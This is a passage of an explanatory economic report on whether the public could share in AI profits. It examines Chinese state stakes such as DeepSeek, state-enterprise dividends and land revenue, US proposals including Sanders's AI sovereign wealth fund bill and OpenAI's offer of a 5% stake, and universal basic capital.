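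State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to private equity in China in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to a Chinese data provider cited in Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. The share rose partly because foreign and private Chinese investors pulled back. The figure covers only private equity, not all funding for Chinese technology. Large companies such as Tencent, for example, pay for much of their AI work out of their own profits.

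China also has a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan. According to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an industry ministry official said in October that the fund had invested in a number of good projects, but did not name the companies or give amounts.

The AI fund's best-known investment is in DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer whose models became famous in early 2025. The state now owns roughly 5% of the company. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts state investors' contribution at about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek's second funding round. All the investors in that round together hold 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The state's part of that is about 4.7% of the company, and the rest of its stake comes from a small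 investment in the first round.

At DeepSeek's latest valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, a 5% stake is worth about 30 billion yuan, or 21 yuan ($3) for each person in China. Even this overstates the public's claim, because private shareholders own part of China Mobile and some of the other state-controlled investors. On the other hand, the 5% may leave out some state ownership, because the state-backed chip maker ChangXin also invested in DeepSeek and seems to be counted as an industrial investor.

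The state got more say in DeepSeek than its money would normally buy. In DeepSeek's first funding round, investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and give up their votes. The national AI fund was the only exception. It invested 1 billion yuan and kept its votes, while Tencent invested 10 billion and got none.

### AI in every industry

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't specify whether that means a percentage of people, firms or devices, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether they have met the targets.

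The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, also call for AI across the economy. Local governments subsidise adoption, in some cases with vouchers for computing power.

Neither document includes a plan to pay people from the returns to AI. The State Council mainly aims to prevent job losses, by assessing the risk AI poses to employment and steering innovation towards uses that create jobs. That could work while AI still needs human help, but it offers little to people whom no employer needs. The recommendations for the five-year plan do include a marked rise in household consumption as a share of the economy, but no numerical target.

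### How much profit reaches the budget

China's state enterprises outside finance made about 4.35 trillion yuan in profit before tax in 2024, according to the finance ministry. A separate state-capital budget, which collects the government's share of the profits and money from selling state assets, took in about 680 billion yuan. The state therefore received at most 16% of the profit as an owner, or about a fifth of what was left after the standard 25% company tax. In 2013 the party had promised to raise state enterprises' payments to the government to 30% of profit by 2020.

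State enterprises also pay taxes, but private ones do too, so those taxes aren't a return on public ownership. Households don't get all of the 680 billion yuan. Some moves into the general budget, where it can pay for services, and some goes back to state enterprises as new capital.

The amounts look small when divided among China's 1.4 billion people:

| China, 2024 | Yuan per person |
|---|---|
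| Average household disposable income | 41,300 |
| State enterprises' profit before tax, outside finance | 3,100 |
| State-capital budget revenue | 480 |

Paying out all of this profit would have raised average income by less than 8% and left the firms with nothing for taxes or investment. Most Chinese income still comes from work, and much of the rest goes to private owners. Near-total automation could make state enterprises' profits far larger, but the government would still have to decide to pay them out.

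State banks add to the profit. The six largest earned about 1.4 trillion yuan in 2024 and paid roughly 30% of it in dividends, partly to private shareholders. But state control of banks can also take money from households. *Wang Xiaolu’s alternative tally of who gets China’s national income* points out that banks can cover the cost of bad loans by paying savers less than a normal rate of interest. Chinese households have about 150 trillion yuan in bank deposits, so a rate one percentage point too low would cost them 1.5 trillion yuan a year, more than twice what the state-capital budget took in.

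### Shares for the pension system

China has tried to connect state enterprises with households more directly. In 2017 the State Council ordered central and local governments to transfer 10% of their equity in most large and medium-sized state firms, including financial ones, to social security funds. By the end of 2020 the central government had transferred shares worth 1.68 trillion yuan from 93 enterprises and financial institutions. The funds receive dividends but don't help run the firms.

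Transferring shares in state enterprises to social security funds gives pensioners a claim on profits without the state selling anything to private buyers, and a government could use the same method for AI companies. But the central government's transfer was worth only about 1,200 yuan per person. At a 3% payout, each person would receive 36 yuan a year, or about $5. The funds also depend on the dividend decisions of enterprises that the state still controls, so a 10% stake brings in little if the enterprises keep most of their profit.

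The people with the greatest need for such income are mostly old and rural. About 180 million people receive the basic pension for residents who did not build up an employee pension. Its national minimum was 143 yuan (about $21) a month in 2025. The average was somewhat higher because local governments and people's own contributions add to it. Retired employees of urban firms received an average of more than 3,000 yuan a month.

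Raising the residents' pension by 1,000 yuan a month would cost about 2.2 trillion yuan a year, which is 1.6% of GDP and roughly half of state enterprises' pre-tax profit in 2024. Paying for it from those profits would be a big change for the enterprises, which would have to invest less or borrow more. The profits from public ownership could still pay for a real improvement in the lives of China's poorest pensioners, but the government has chosen to use most of the money for other things.

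### The money from land

China's most lucrative public asset in recent decades has been land. Only local governments may turn farmland into building land. They compensate the village, develop the site and sell the right to use it, sometimes for hundreds of times what they paid. Wang attributes part of this gain to urbanisation, which raises the land's value, and part to monopoly profit. Both are rents, like Norway's oil income.

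In 2021 Chinese governments received 8.7 trillion yuan from land, about 29% of their total revenue and almost 13 times what the state-capital budget collected in 2024. China thus captured a large rent for the public sector without taxing wages. Unlike Norway, it did not save the money in a fund or limit how much of it officials could spend each year. Local governments spent much of it on construction and borrowed more. When the property bubble collapsed, their land revenue fell sharply but the debts remained. Wang estimates that government debt, including hidden local borrowing, was 96% of GDP in 2023, compared with 56% in official figures.

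Wang adds up government spending from every official account and finds that it rose from 19% of national income in 1998 to 41% in 2020. He treats this as a better measure of the state's share of the economy than the government's official income, which leaves out land sales and borrowing. In official data, households had 61.2% of disposable income in 2023, companies 22.4% and the government only 16.4%.

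His measure probably overstates the government's share, because a city that borrows from savers and later repays them has not taken their income. Wang replies that much of the debt will never be repaid in full, and that savers, taxpayers or consumers will eventually bear the loss. That seems right for some of the debt, but nobody knows how much.

The comparison of what governments spend money on is more convincing. In 2020, China's total government spending was about the same share of GDP as the OECD average, but only 33% of it went on social security, health and education, compared with 66% in the OECD. If total spending were 41% of national income in both, these three categories would come to about 14% of national income in China and 27% in the OECD. The gap may have been unusually wide that year because many rich countries were paying large pandemic benefits, but these temporary benefits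 are unlikely to explain all of it.

People also benefit from public investment. A new metro line saves its passengers time even if it never makes a profit, so counting only welfare, health and education understates what Chinese people get from their government. But state-controlled investment made up 59% of all fixed investment in 2020, and Wang thinks much of it was inefficient. An underused airport, for example, employs builders for a few years but then gives most households very little.

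Chinese households have consumed less than 40% of GDP for several years, down from around 50% in the 1980s and 1990s. Household consumption is about two thirds of GDP in the United States and about half in Germany. Some of China's gap reflects high saving, but people save more when they can't count on a decent pension or affordable medical care.

### What industrial policy costs

The state also gives up a lot of money to support industries it favours. *Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), estimates the cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land at about 4% of GDP a year. Applied to 2024, that would be 5.4 trillion yuan, or about 3,800 yuan per person, which is eight times what the state-capital budget received. Private firms get part of this support, so the state is often subsidising companies that it doesn't own and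 whose profits it can share in only through taxes.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues also estimate that industrial policy lowers productivity by about 1.2%, meaning that China produces that much less from the same workers and capital. Subsidies lead favoured firms to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers keep production too low elsewhere. The estimate covers only this misallocation, so it leaves out any gains from firms learning to make better products. The loss matters, but it isn't ruinous for an economy that has grown as fast as China's.

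Chen, Herrera and Lugauer (2022), in *Policy and Misallocation*, find a similar problem in data on individual firms. In an efficient industry, money tends to move from firms that use it badly to firms that use it well, which narrows the differences in their returns. After the government targeted an industry for support, those differences grew relative to those in industries it had not targeted. This suggests the support kept money and workers in weaker firms.

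Shipbuilding is one of the best-studied cases. *China's Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur) finds that massive government support greatly increased China's investment in shipyards and its share of the world market. The support also left the industry with many small producers and idle yards. Subsidies for production and investment could be justified if the aim was market share, but subsidies for opening new yards were wasteful.

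An earlier study by Kalouptsidi estimated that without subsidies, China's shipbuilding industry would have been half as large and Japan would have gained most of the lost business. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that the subsidies lowered ship prices, but that these gains were small compared with the subsidies' estimated cost of $4 billion. The subsidies gave China the industry it wanted, though taxpayers probably did not recover the cost.

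### Cheap products instead of profits

Chinese industrial policy looks most successful in batteries and electric cars. From 2015 to 2019, the government subsidised buyers of electric cars only if the cars had Chinese-made batteries. *Why China Succeeds* (2026), a favourable account, credits three decades of such policies with giving China the world's leading position in both products. Government support also helped China's solar panel industry rise in a similar way, and the price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. It is hard to say how much of this success the subsidies caused, because we don't know how these industries would have grown without them, but China now makes good electric cars at prices that many foreign firms can't match.

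Falling prices also share the returns to capital, though the payment formula at the start leaves this out. Suppose a monopoly could make an electric car for 100,000 yuan and sell it for 130,000. If the state helps twenty rivals enter the market and the price falls to 100,000, each buyer gains 30,000 yuan and the monopoly rent disappears. The state earns less as a shareholder, but the gain goes directly to buyers, and no official can decide to keep it.

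AI could follow the same path. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, which makes it harder for other developers to charge monopoly prices. If AI services became almost free, people would benefit even if the companies providing them earned only a normal return. A state that had invested in those companies would then not receive the large profits it had expected.

Relying on cheap products has two problems. Some of the gain goes abroad, since foreigners can also buy the cars and download the models. García-Herrero and Schindowski (2024) list cheaper green technology as a possible benefit of China's policy for Europe, and excess Chinese production as a danger. The bigger problem is that families who lose their wages still need an income to buy even cheap things, and housing and land would not necessarily become cheaper.

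### The argument over welfare

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has long opposed broad cash payments. In a 2021 speech on "common prosperity", his programme for reducing inequality, he warned against "welfarism" that supports lazy people. Bloomberg's *Xi’s AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026) reports that he feared pandemic handouts would set a precedent that could backfire on the party, and that in December 2021 he criticised countries that had "embraced populism".

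His caution has some basis. China's population is ageing quickly, local governments are heavily in debt, and benefits are politically hard to withdraw once people depend on them. But the worry about laziness, like the worry that Alaska's dividend makes people work less, would matter little under near-total automation.

The government has already become a little less strict. In 2025 it introduced a national cash payment of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, regardless of the parents' income. Chinese leaders, however, present it mainly as a way to support families and raise the birth rate.

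Wang wants a much larger change. He recommends spending less on investment and administration and more on public services and social protection. He would also move enough state assets into the social security fund to extend its coverage and reduce firms' required contributions. Finally, he would reform household registration, which still gives rural and urban residents different access to public benefits. Under his proposal, the assets would still be used for the public's benefit, but people would have a stronger claim on the income.

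The government could also sell state enterprises. Rhodium Group's *Fire Sale* notes that serious reform of these firms has not been considered for some time, but suggests that falling tax revenue and local debts could change that. Sales would raise money quickly, but if automation later shifted most income to capital, the government would have sold its claim on that income just before it became most valuable. The public could still share in the income if ownership were widely spread or the government taxed the buyers effectively.

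Marxist scholars in China tend to see ownership as the main issue. In *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, Yang argues that AI does not cause inequality by itself, but that private owners use it to weaken workers' bargaining power and keep the gains. He thinks socialist ownership could make it possible to combine efficiency with fairness. His argument draws on Marx's distinction between a machine and the way an economy uses it.

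Yang is right that who gets rich from a machine can depend on who owns it. A publicly owned robot factory could pay everyone. But most of the profit from China's state enterprises, which legally belong to "the whole people", never reaches the people as cash or services. China is not a full test of Yang's point, because private owners hold most of its wealth and most of DeepSeek, but private ownership doesn't explain why the firms the state already owns pay out so little. Public ownership allows a government to share profits, but the government still needs a reason to do so.

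### How the party controls companies

The Communist Party's power over companies doesn't depend on how many shares the state owns. Party rules require any firm with at least three party members to have a party organisation. In state enterprises, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, and the party appoints the heads of the most important firms. In many private companies the party organisation does little more than hold meetings, but officials can use it to influence the company if they want to.

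The state can also buy a special stake, often just 1%, that comes with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 1% stake brings in almost no income. The state buys it to gain influence, especially over what the company publishes. The voting rights that the AI fund kept at DeepSeek may serve a similar purpose.

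Between 2020 and 2022 the government showed how much power it had over companies it did not own. In November 2020 regulators stopped a share sale of more than $34 billion by the payments company Ant Group, days before trading was due to start and soon after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. In 2021 they fined Alibaba, the online retailer he also founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and in 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws. The government also banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects.

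Some of these actions had ordinary justifications. Alibaba, for example, had pressed merchants not to sell on rival sites, which competition authorities elsewhere might also have punished. But companies had little chance of challenging the decisions in court, and investors could not tell which industry would be next. That uncertainty may help explain why private investors pulled back and the state came to supply so much of the capital for new technology firms. In February 2025 Xi met Ma, Liang and other business leaders in a public show of support.

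The campaign did produce money for social purposes. Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for common prosperity projects. Together, the pledges equal about 140 yuan per person in China, spread over several years. The companies chose the projects, under obvious political pressure, and no citizen gained a right to any of the money.

### Who checks the owner

The institutions that could make the state share its profits are weak. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approves the budget and receives reports on state assets, but it has never voted down a government budget, and the party controls who can become a member of the Congress. Chinese citizens legally own the state enterprises, but they can't replace the managers or sue for a dividend.

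Officials sometimes expose problems. The 2018 report on state financial assets, the first to count them in full, warned of poor management and called for clearer legal accountability, according to Caixin Global. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the head of the national chip fund and several people who had managed its investments. These checks can stop managers from stealing from the state, but they don't help citizens who think the state is spending its profits on the wrong things, because the investigators also answer to the party.

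Public anger can still affect policy. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against strict pandemic controls, and the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. But the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, so the protests may not have been the only reason. As with Saudi Arabia's reversal of its pay cuts in 2017, outsiders can't tell how much public anger mattered.

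China's government also has economic reasons, which the Gulf monarchies mostly lack, to take its people into account. It relies on hundreds of millions of workers and collects much of its tax revenue when people buy things. Automation would end its reliance on workers, and taxes on purchases would keep raising revenue only if people still had money to spend. To maintain its tax revenue, the government might have to start paying households or find a way to tax the machines directly.

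## The United States: proposals for a public stake in AI companies

Private investors own almost all of the American AI industry. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each suggested giving the public a stake, but of very different sizes. Sanders's bill would put half of every large AI business in a public fund, enough to pay each American about $1,000 a year if the companies generated the cash. OpenAI has reportedly offered 5% of its own shares, which would pay each American about $6 a year.

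### A tax paid in shares

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would create a tax that companies pay in their own stock instead of cash. A company would owe the tax once its yearly AI sales passed $200 million, counting sales from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, large AI models and advanced robots. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) points out that a sales threshold also covers companies that don't yet make a profit.

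Each company would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100. The company would own the same buildings and chips, but its value would be split among twice as many shares, so a share worth $10 would fall to about $5. The company would lose no money, but its existing shareholders would lose about half the value of their holdings.

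Those shareholders include ordinary people with retirement savings, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes, but most would probably still come out ahead. The poorer half of Americans own about 1% of household-held stock, so in a $7 trillion transfer they would give up roughly $70 billion, or $400 each, and might receive $1,000 each a year. Their loss would be larger if it included all their pension fund holdings.

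Companies that also sell other things, such as Microsoft and Amazon, would have 90 days to turn their AI business into a separate company, and the tax would apply only to that company. Axios doubts that anyone could cleanly separate AI from the rest of a business, since a search engine that writes its own answers, for example, belongs to both. The bill would also bar non-AI businesses from owning AI companies. Read literally, this could force Google to sell its shares in Anthropic, although *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google had just bought about $10 billion more of them.

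### The seven commissioners

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Some seats would require a particular background, such as labour, fund management, AI or privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

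The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also elect as many company directors as its shares allowed. These directors could put the commission's goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

Sanders wants control at least as much as money. He says the voting shares would let Americans prevent AI developments that would harm them (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) also treats whether the public gets a say in how a few companies change work and public debate as the main issue.

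### What each American would get

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices, and proposes a payout of 5% a year:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 per person

American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect. That is about $35,000 for every person in the country. The payout would replace only 3% of those earnings, and replacing all of them would take a fund of $240 trillion. AI companies could become far more valuable under near-total automation, but even if their value rose tenfold, each person would get about $10,000 a year, less than a third of current earnings per person.

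The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing, but it doesn't promise anyone $1,000. Congress would have to approve the money every year and could approve less, as Alaska's legislators have often done with their dividend.

### Where the cash would come from

A rising share price increases a fund's value but gives it no cash to pay out. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the cash would come from company dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so they would have to pay out about $700 billion for the government to receive $350 billion on its half. That is more than the roughly $600 billion that the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential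 Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) projects for all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026.

Even profitable companies might not earn enough to pay out the promised 5% of their value each year. A company valued at 20 times its yearly profit would have to pay out all of that profit, and at 40 times, the whole profit would cover only half the promised amount. Anthropic reported a profit for the second quarter of 2026, but *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

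The bill states that no payout may require the fund to sell shares. This is narrower than the ban on selling that Roll Call describes, and seems to let the commission sell for other reasons, such as spreading the fund's risk. The rule would stop politicians from spending the fund's capital, but it would also limit the public's payouts to what company directors chose to distribute. China's state enterprises have kept most of their profit under a similar arrangement. Congress could borrow to make larger payouts, but taxpayers would then owe the interest.

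### OpenAI's 5% offer

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper that proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, OpenAI could donate some of its shares to start the fund.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March. Altman reportedly wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

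The table applies the same 5% payout to stakes of different sizes, including those that the government already holds in other industries.

| Stake | Value | Payout per American each year |
|---|---|---|
| Half of every large AI business (Sanders's bill) | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| 5% of the same businesses | $700 billion | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| Federal stakes in other industries, by size of deal | $27 billion | $4 |

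OpenAI presents the offer as a way to share the gains from AI. Some investors interviewed for Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* saw it as a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the government. News of the talks came six days after OpenAI delayed the full release of a model at the government's request. Altman had been suggesting a public fund for some time and may sincerely want one, but at $6 a person, the offer would probably improve OpenAI's relations with Washington more than it would raise household incomes.

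The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. No agreement seems to have followed.

### The stakes the government already has

The Trump administration has been acquiring shares in companies since 2025. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion in defence, energy, semiconductors and critical minerals. In the best-known deal, the government converted grants to the chip maker Intel into a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 a share. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios. That is an excellent return, but other chip makers' shares had also risen, and one good investment is little evidence that officials can choose investments well.

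Citizens have no claim to any of this money. Income from the shares goes to the government without a fixed purpose, and Schena knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who lose their jobs. Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. But Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that no formal fund exists and an executive order cannot create one.

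In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies too, which would make the public partners in "this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Companies would give up the shares voluntarily, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Officials also discussed putting AI shares into children's investment accounts. The Congressional Research Service noted that the White House had released no details by July.

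### Promises to share very large profits

Companies could also promise to give away some of their profits without giving up equity. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a "windfall clause", a contract that would bind an AI company to donate money if its profits reached a significant fraction of world output. In one illustration, the company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

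World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with a profit of $500 billion would therefore owe $3.8 billion, less than 50 cents for each person on Earth. At $3 trillion it would owe about $370 billion, or $45 each. Companies might agree to this because they don't expect to earn so much, but they would pay the money only if a single company dominated the world economy. If many companies split the same profits, they might owe nothing.

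No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent, but it replaced this limit with ordinary shares in 2025. Other companies may also drop voluntary promises before the windfall arrives.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such gifts could do a great deal of good, but they would not give people who lose their wages a right to an income.

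### Is AI like oil?

Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil, but the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that the value of AI depends on private firms continuing to innovate. Oil keeps much of its value if nobody invests for a year, whereas AI chips and models quickly become outdated. A government that takes too large a share could therefore shrink the AI industry.

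Oil fields need investment too, and oil companies in Norway accept a 78% tax because the state bears most of the cost of that investment. The effect on AI investment would also depend on whether the government shared the cost. Under Sanders's bill, if an AI company invested its profits instead of paying them out as dividends, the government would bear half the cost by giving up its half of those dividends, and would later receive half the return.

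But many AI companies raise money by selling new shares. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sales. Under the bill, a company would have to give the government a free share for every new share it issued.

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, and the government and private owners each hold half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that turns out to be worth exactly what it cost.

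| Billion dollars | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 50 | 55 |
| Existing private owners | 50 | 45 |
| New investors | 0 | 10 |
| Whole company | 100 | 110 |

The existing private owners would lose $5 billion on an investment that broke even, and would gain only if the data centre were worth more than $20 billion, twice its cost. Sanders calls his tax "one-time", but it would also apply each time a company raised money from shareholders. Companies could borrow instead, though that is risky for firms that lose money. Congress could remove the problem by making the fund pay for its new shares, as Norway pays its part of the cost of oil fields, but the fund would need cash for that as well.

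The $200 million threshold might also lead some founders to keep their companies small or start them abroad, because a company just below it could lose half its value to the government by making one more sale. The bill contains rules against moving a company's legal home to avoid the tax, but they would not stop someone from founding a new company in another country.

Sanders argues that AI, like oil, is a public resource, because companies trained their models on the books, art, research and conversations of millions of people. DeHaven replies that Norway and Alaska collected money from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The training data gives the public a reasonable claim to some of the value of AI, but it doesn't explain why the right share is 50%. People all over the world created that material, but the bill would pay only people in the United States.

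The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law in court. They would probably argue that the government was seizing property without compensation, while the law's defenders would call the transfer a tax.

### Owning companies while regulating them

A government that owns AI shares has a financial reason to regulate AI companies gently. Axios calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and more if the company grew. DeHaven points out that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. Prospect suggests that Altman would consider giving up 5% of OpenAI a bargain if it protected the company from stricter rules.

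The government already has some of this incentive because it taxes profits. At the current federal rate of 21%, it collects $21 of every additional $100 a company earns before tax. If it also owned 5% of the company, its total claim would rise to about $25, and if it owned half, to about $60. A 5% stake would therefore change the government's financial interest only slightly, although negotiating the deal might bring officials and executives closer together.

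Sanders wants the government to use its shares to restrain companies, and his bill protects directors who choose safety over profit. But the commission would face pressure from people who want larger payments. A safety rule that lowered the value of AI companies by 10% would cut the planned payout by about $100 a person. Voters would find a 10% cut much harder to accept if the payment were most of their income.

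Companies might also influence the commissioners. The bill excludes anyone who has worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and it bars commissioners from owning AI shares or taking a job with an AI company for five years after they leave. The commission must also publish its votes at least quarterly. These are good safeguards against personal gain, but they don't keep out party politics. If one party controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency, it could choose all seven commissioners, although no more than four could be its members.

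The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, also worries about competition, because a fund that owned half of every rival would profit from higher prices across the industry. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's directors have the same goals. Higher prices would also be a poor way to fund a dividend, since if AI companies charged each American another $100, the fund would own at most half of the extra profit.

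The Hoover Institution recommends copying Canada's protections for its public pension fund. Independent directors choose the investments, and politicians can change the fund's governing law only with broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. The United States has no direct equivalent to that requirement, since a later Congress could change an ordinary law by itself. Congress created Social Security in 1935 with a plan to build up large reserves from payroll taxes, but largely abandoned that plan within four years.

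### If AI shares fell

Sanders's office claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. That is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If the share price halved, the planned payment would also halve, from about $1,000 to $500.

Investors have often lost money when booms in new technologies ended. The Congressional Research Service lists canals in the 1830s, railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s. Norway reduces this risk by owning shares in thousands of companies across many industries, whereas Sanders's fund would hold only AI businesses. A crash could also tempt the government to rescue companies it partly owned. The bill forbids using the fund's money for rescues, but Congress could pay for them from other sources.

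One advantage of a fund invested only in AI is that it would partly insure people against automation. If AI took over most work and its owners became very rich, the fund would grow just as people lost their wages. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would shrink, but most people would still have jobs.

The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers without making AI companies very profitable. This could happen if free models like DeepSeek's kept prices low. Sanders's fund would be partly protected because it would also own data centres, chip makers and robot makers, which gain at software's expense in Growiec and colleagues' long-run model. A stake in OpenAI alone would give the public much less protection.

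### Does half the stock mean half the votes?

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale shows how little control may come with ordinary shares. The company has five classes of stock and offered only one to the public. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that the seven founders control Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

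Lichtenberg reports that the founders can give away 80% of their stock without losing the special vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. If the government received 5% of all the other voting shares, and each of those shares carried one vote, it would have about 2.5% of the votes.

Sanders's bill tries to deal with such arrangements by giving the government half of every class of stock. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share, and the result would depend on how many votes that share carried.

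| Share of general votes | Founders' Class F share | Government | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50.1% | 0% | 49.9% |
| The two Class F shares split the special votes | 25.05% | 50% | 24.95% |
| The founders' share keeps all the special votes | 50.1% | 24.95% | 24.95% |

The bill overrides company rules that would prevent Anthropic from issuing the new share, but not clearly those that set how many votes each share carries. A court might have to decide whether the voting rules still apply.

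Even with exactly half the votes, the commission could not pass its own proposals without support from other shareholders, though it could block those that needed a majority, such as a merger. Directors and managers also make most of the important decisions, including which AI models to release. If Anthropic's trust still elects directors through its own class of stock, as it did when the company set it up, a literal reading of the bill would give the government half of that class too. Neither the government nor the trust could then be sure of electing directors without the other's agreement.

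A small stake can also carry influence, as the Chinese state's does at DeepSeek. An American government that mainly wanted influence over safety could ask for a special share with a veto over certain decisions, or it could regulate companies without owning them, but neither would give people an income.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Sanders's bill had been in the Senate Finance Committee since June with only one sponsor, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he would have to reintroduce it.

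The new Congress may be more sympathetic. In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. But Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that some progressives, looking ahead to the 2028 presidential election, are already planning what to do with the government's existing stakes.

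A small voluntary stake is more likely to become law before then, because both Trump and OpenAI have shown interest in one. But even if every large AI company gave up a 5% stake, the payment would be only about $100 per person each year at the valuations Sanders's office uses.

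## Shares held by individuals: Russia's vouchers, children's accounts and universal basic capital

Under Sanders's bill, Congress would decide every year how much of the fund's money to pay out. Universal basic capital (UBC) would remove that decision, because each person would own a claim on companies and receive the dividends directly, like any other shareholder. The United States has begun to give children small investment accounts along these lines. In 1992, Russia tried something much larger by offering every citizen a voucher for shares in state industry, but few Russians gained a lasting income from it.

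### Designs for universal ownership

In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons, a currency that could buy only company shares, mostly through mutual funds. Nobody could buy shares with ordinary money or sell them for it. People could swap one company's shares for another's at coupon prices, and they would receive their part of the profits in cash. When they died, their holdings would return to the state, which would issue coupons to the next generation. The rich could not buy out the poor, but share prices would still show which companies investors thought were well run.

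Garman's 2025 proposal, which Growiec and colleagues describe, would make large companies transfer part of their stock-market value to a public fund, which would give everyone an equal number of "supershares". A company's contribution could depend on its sales within the country, so it would gain little by moving abroad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mentioned universal capital accounts, in which each person would hold their own investments.

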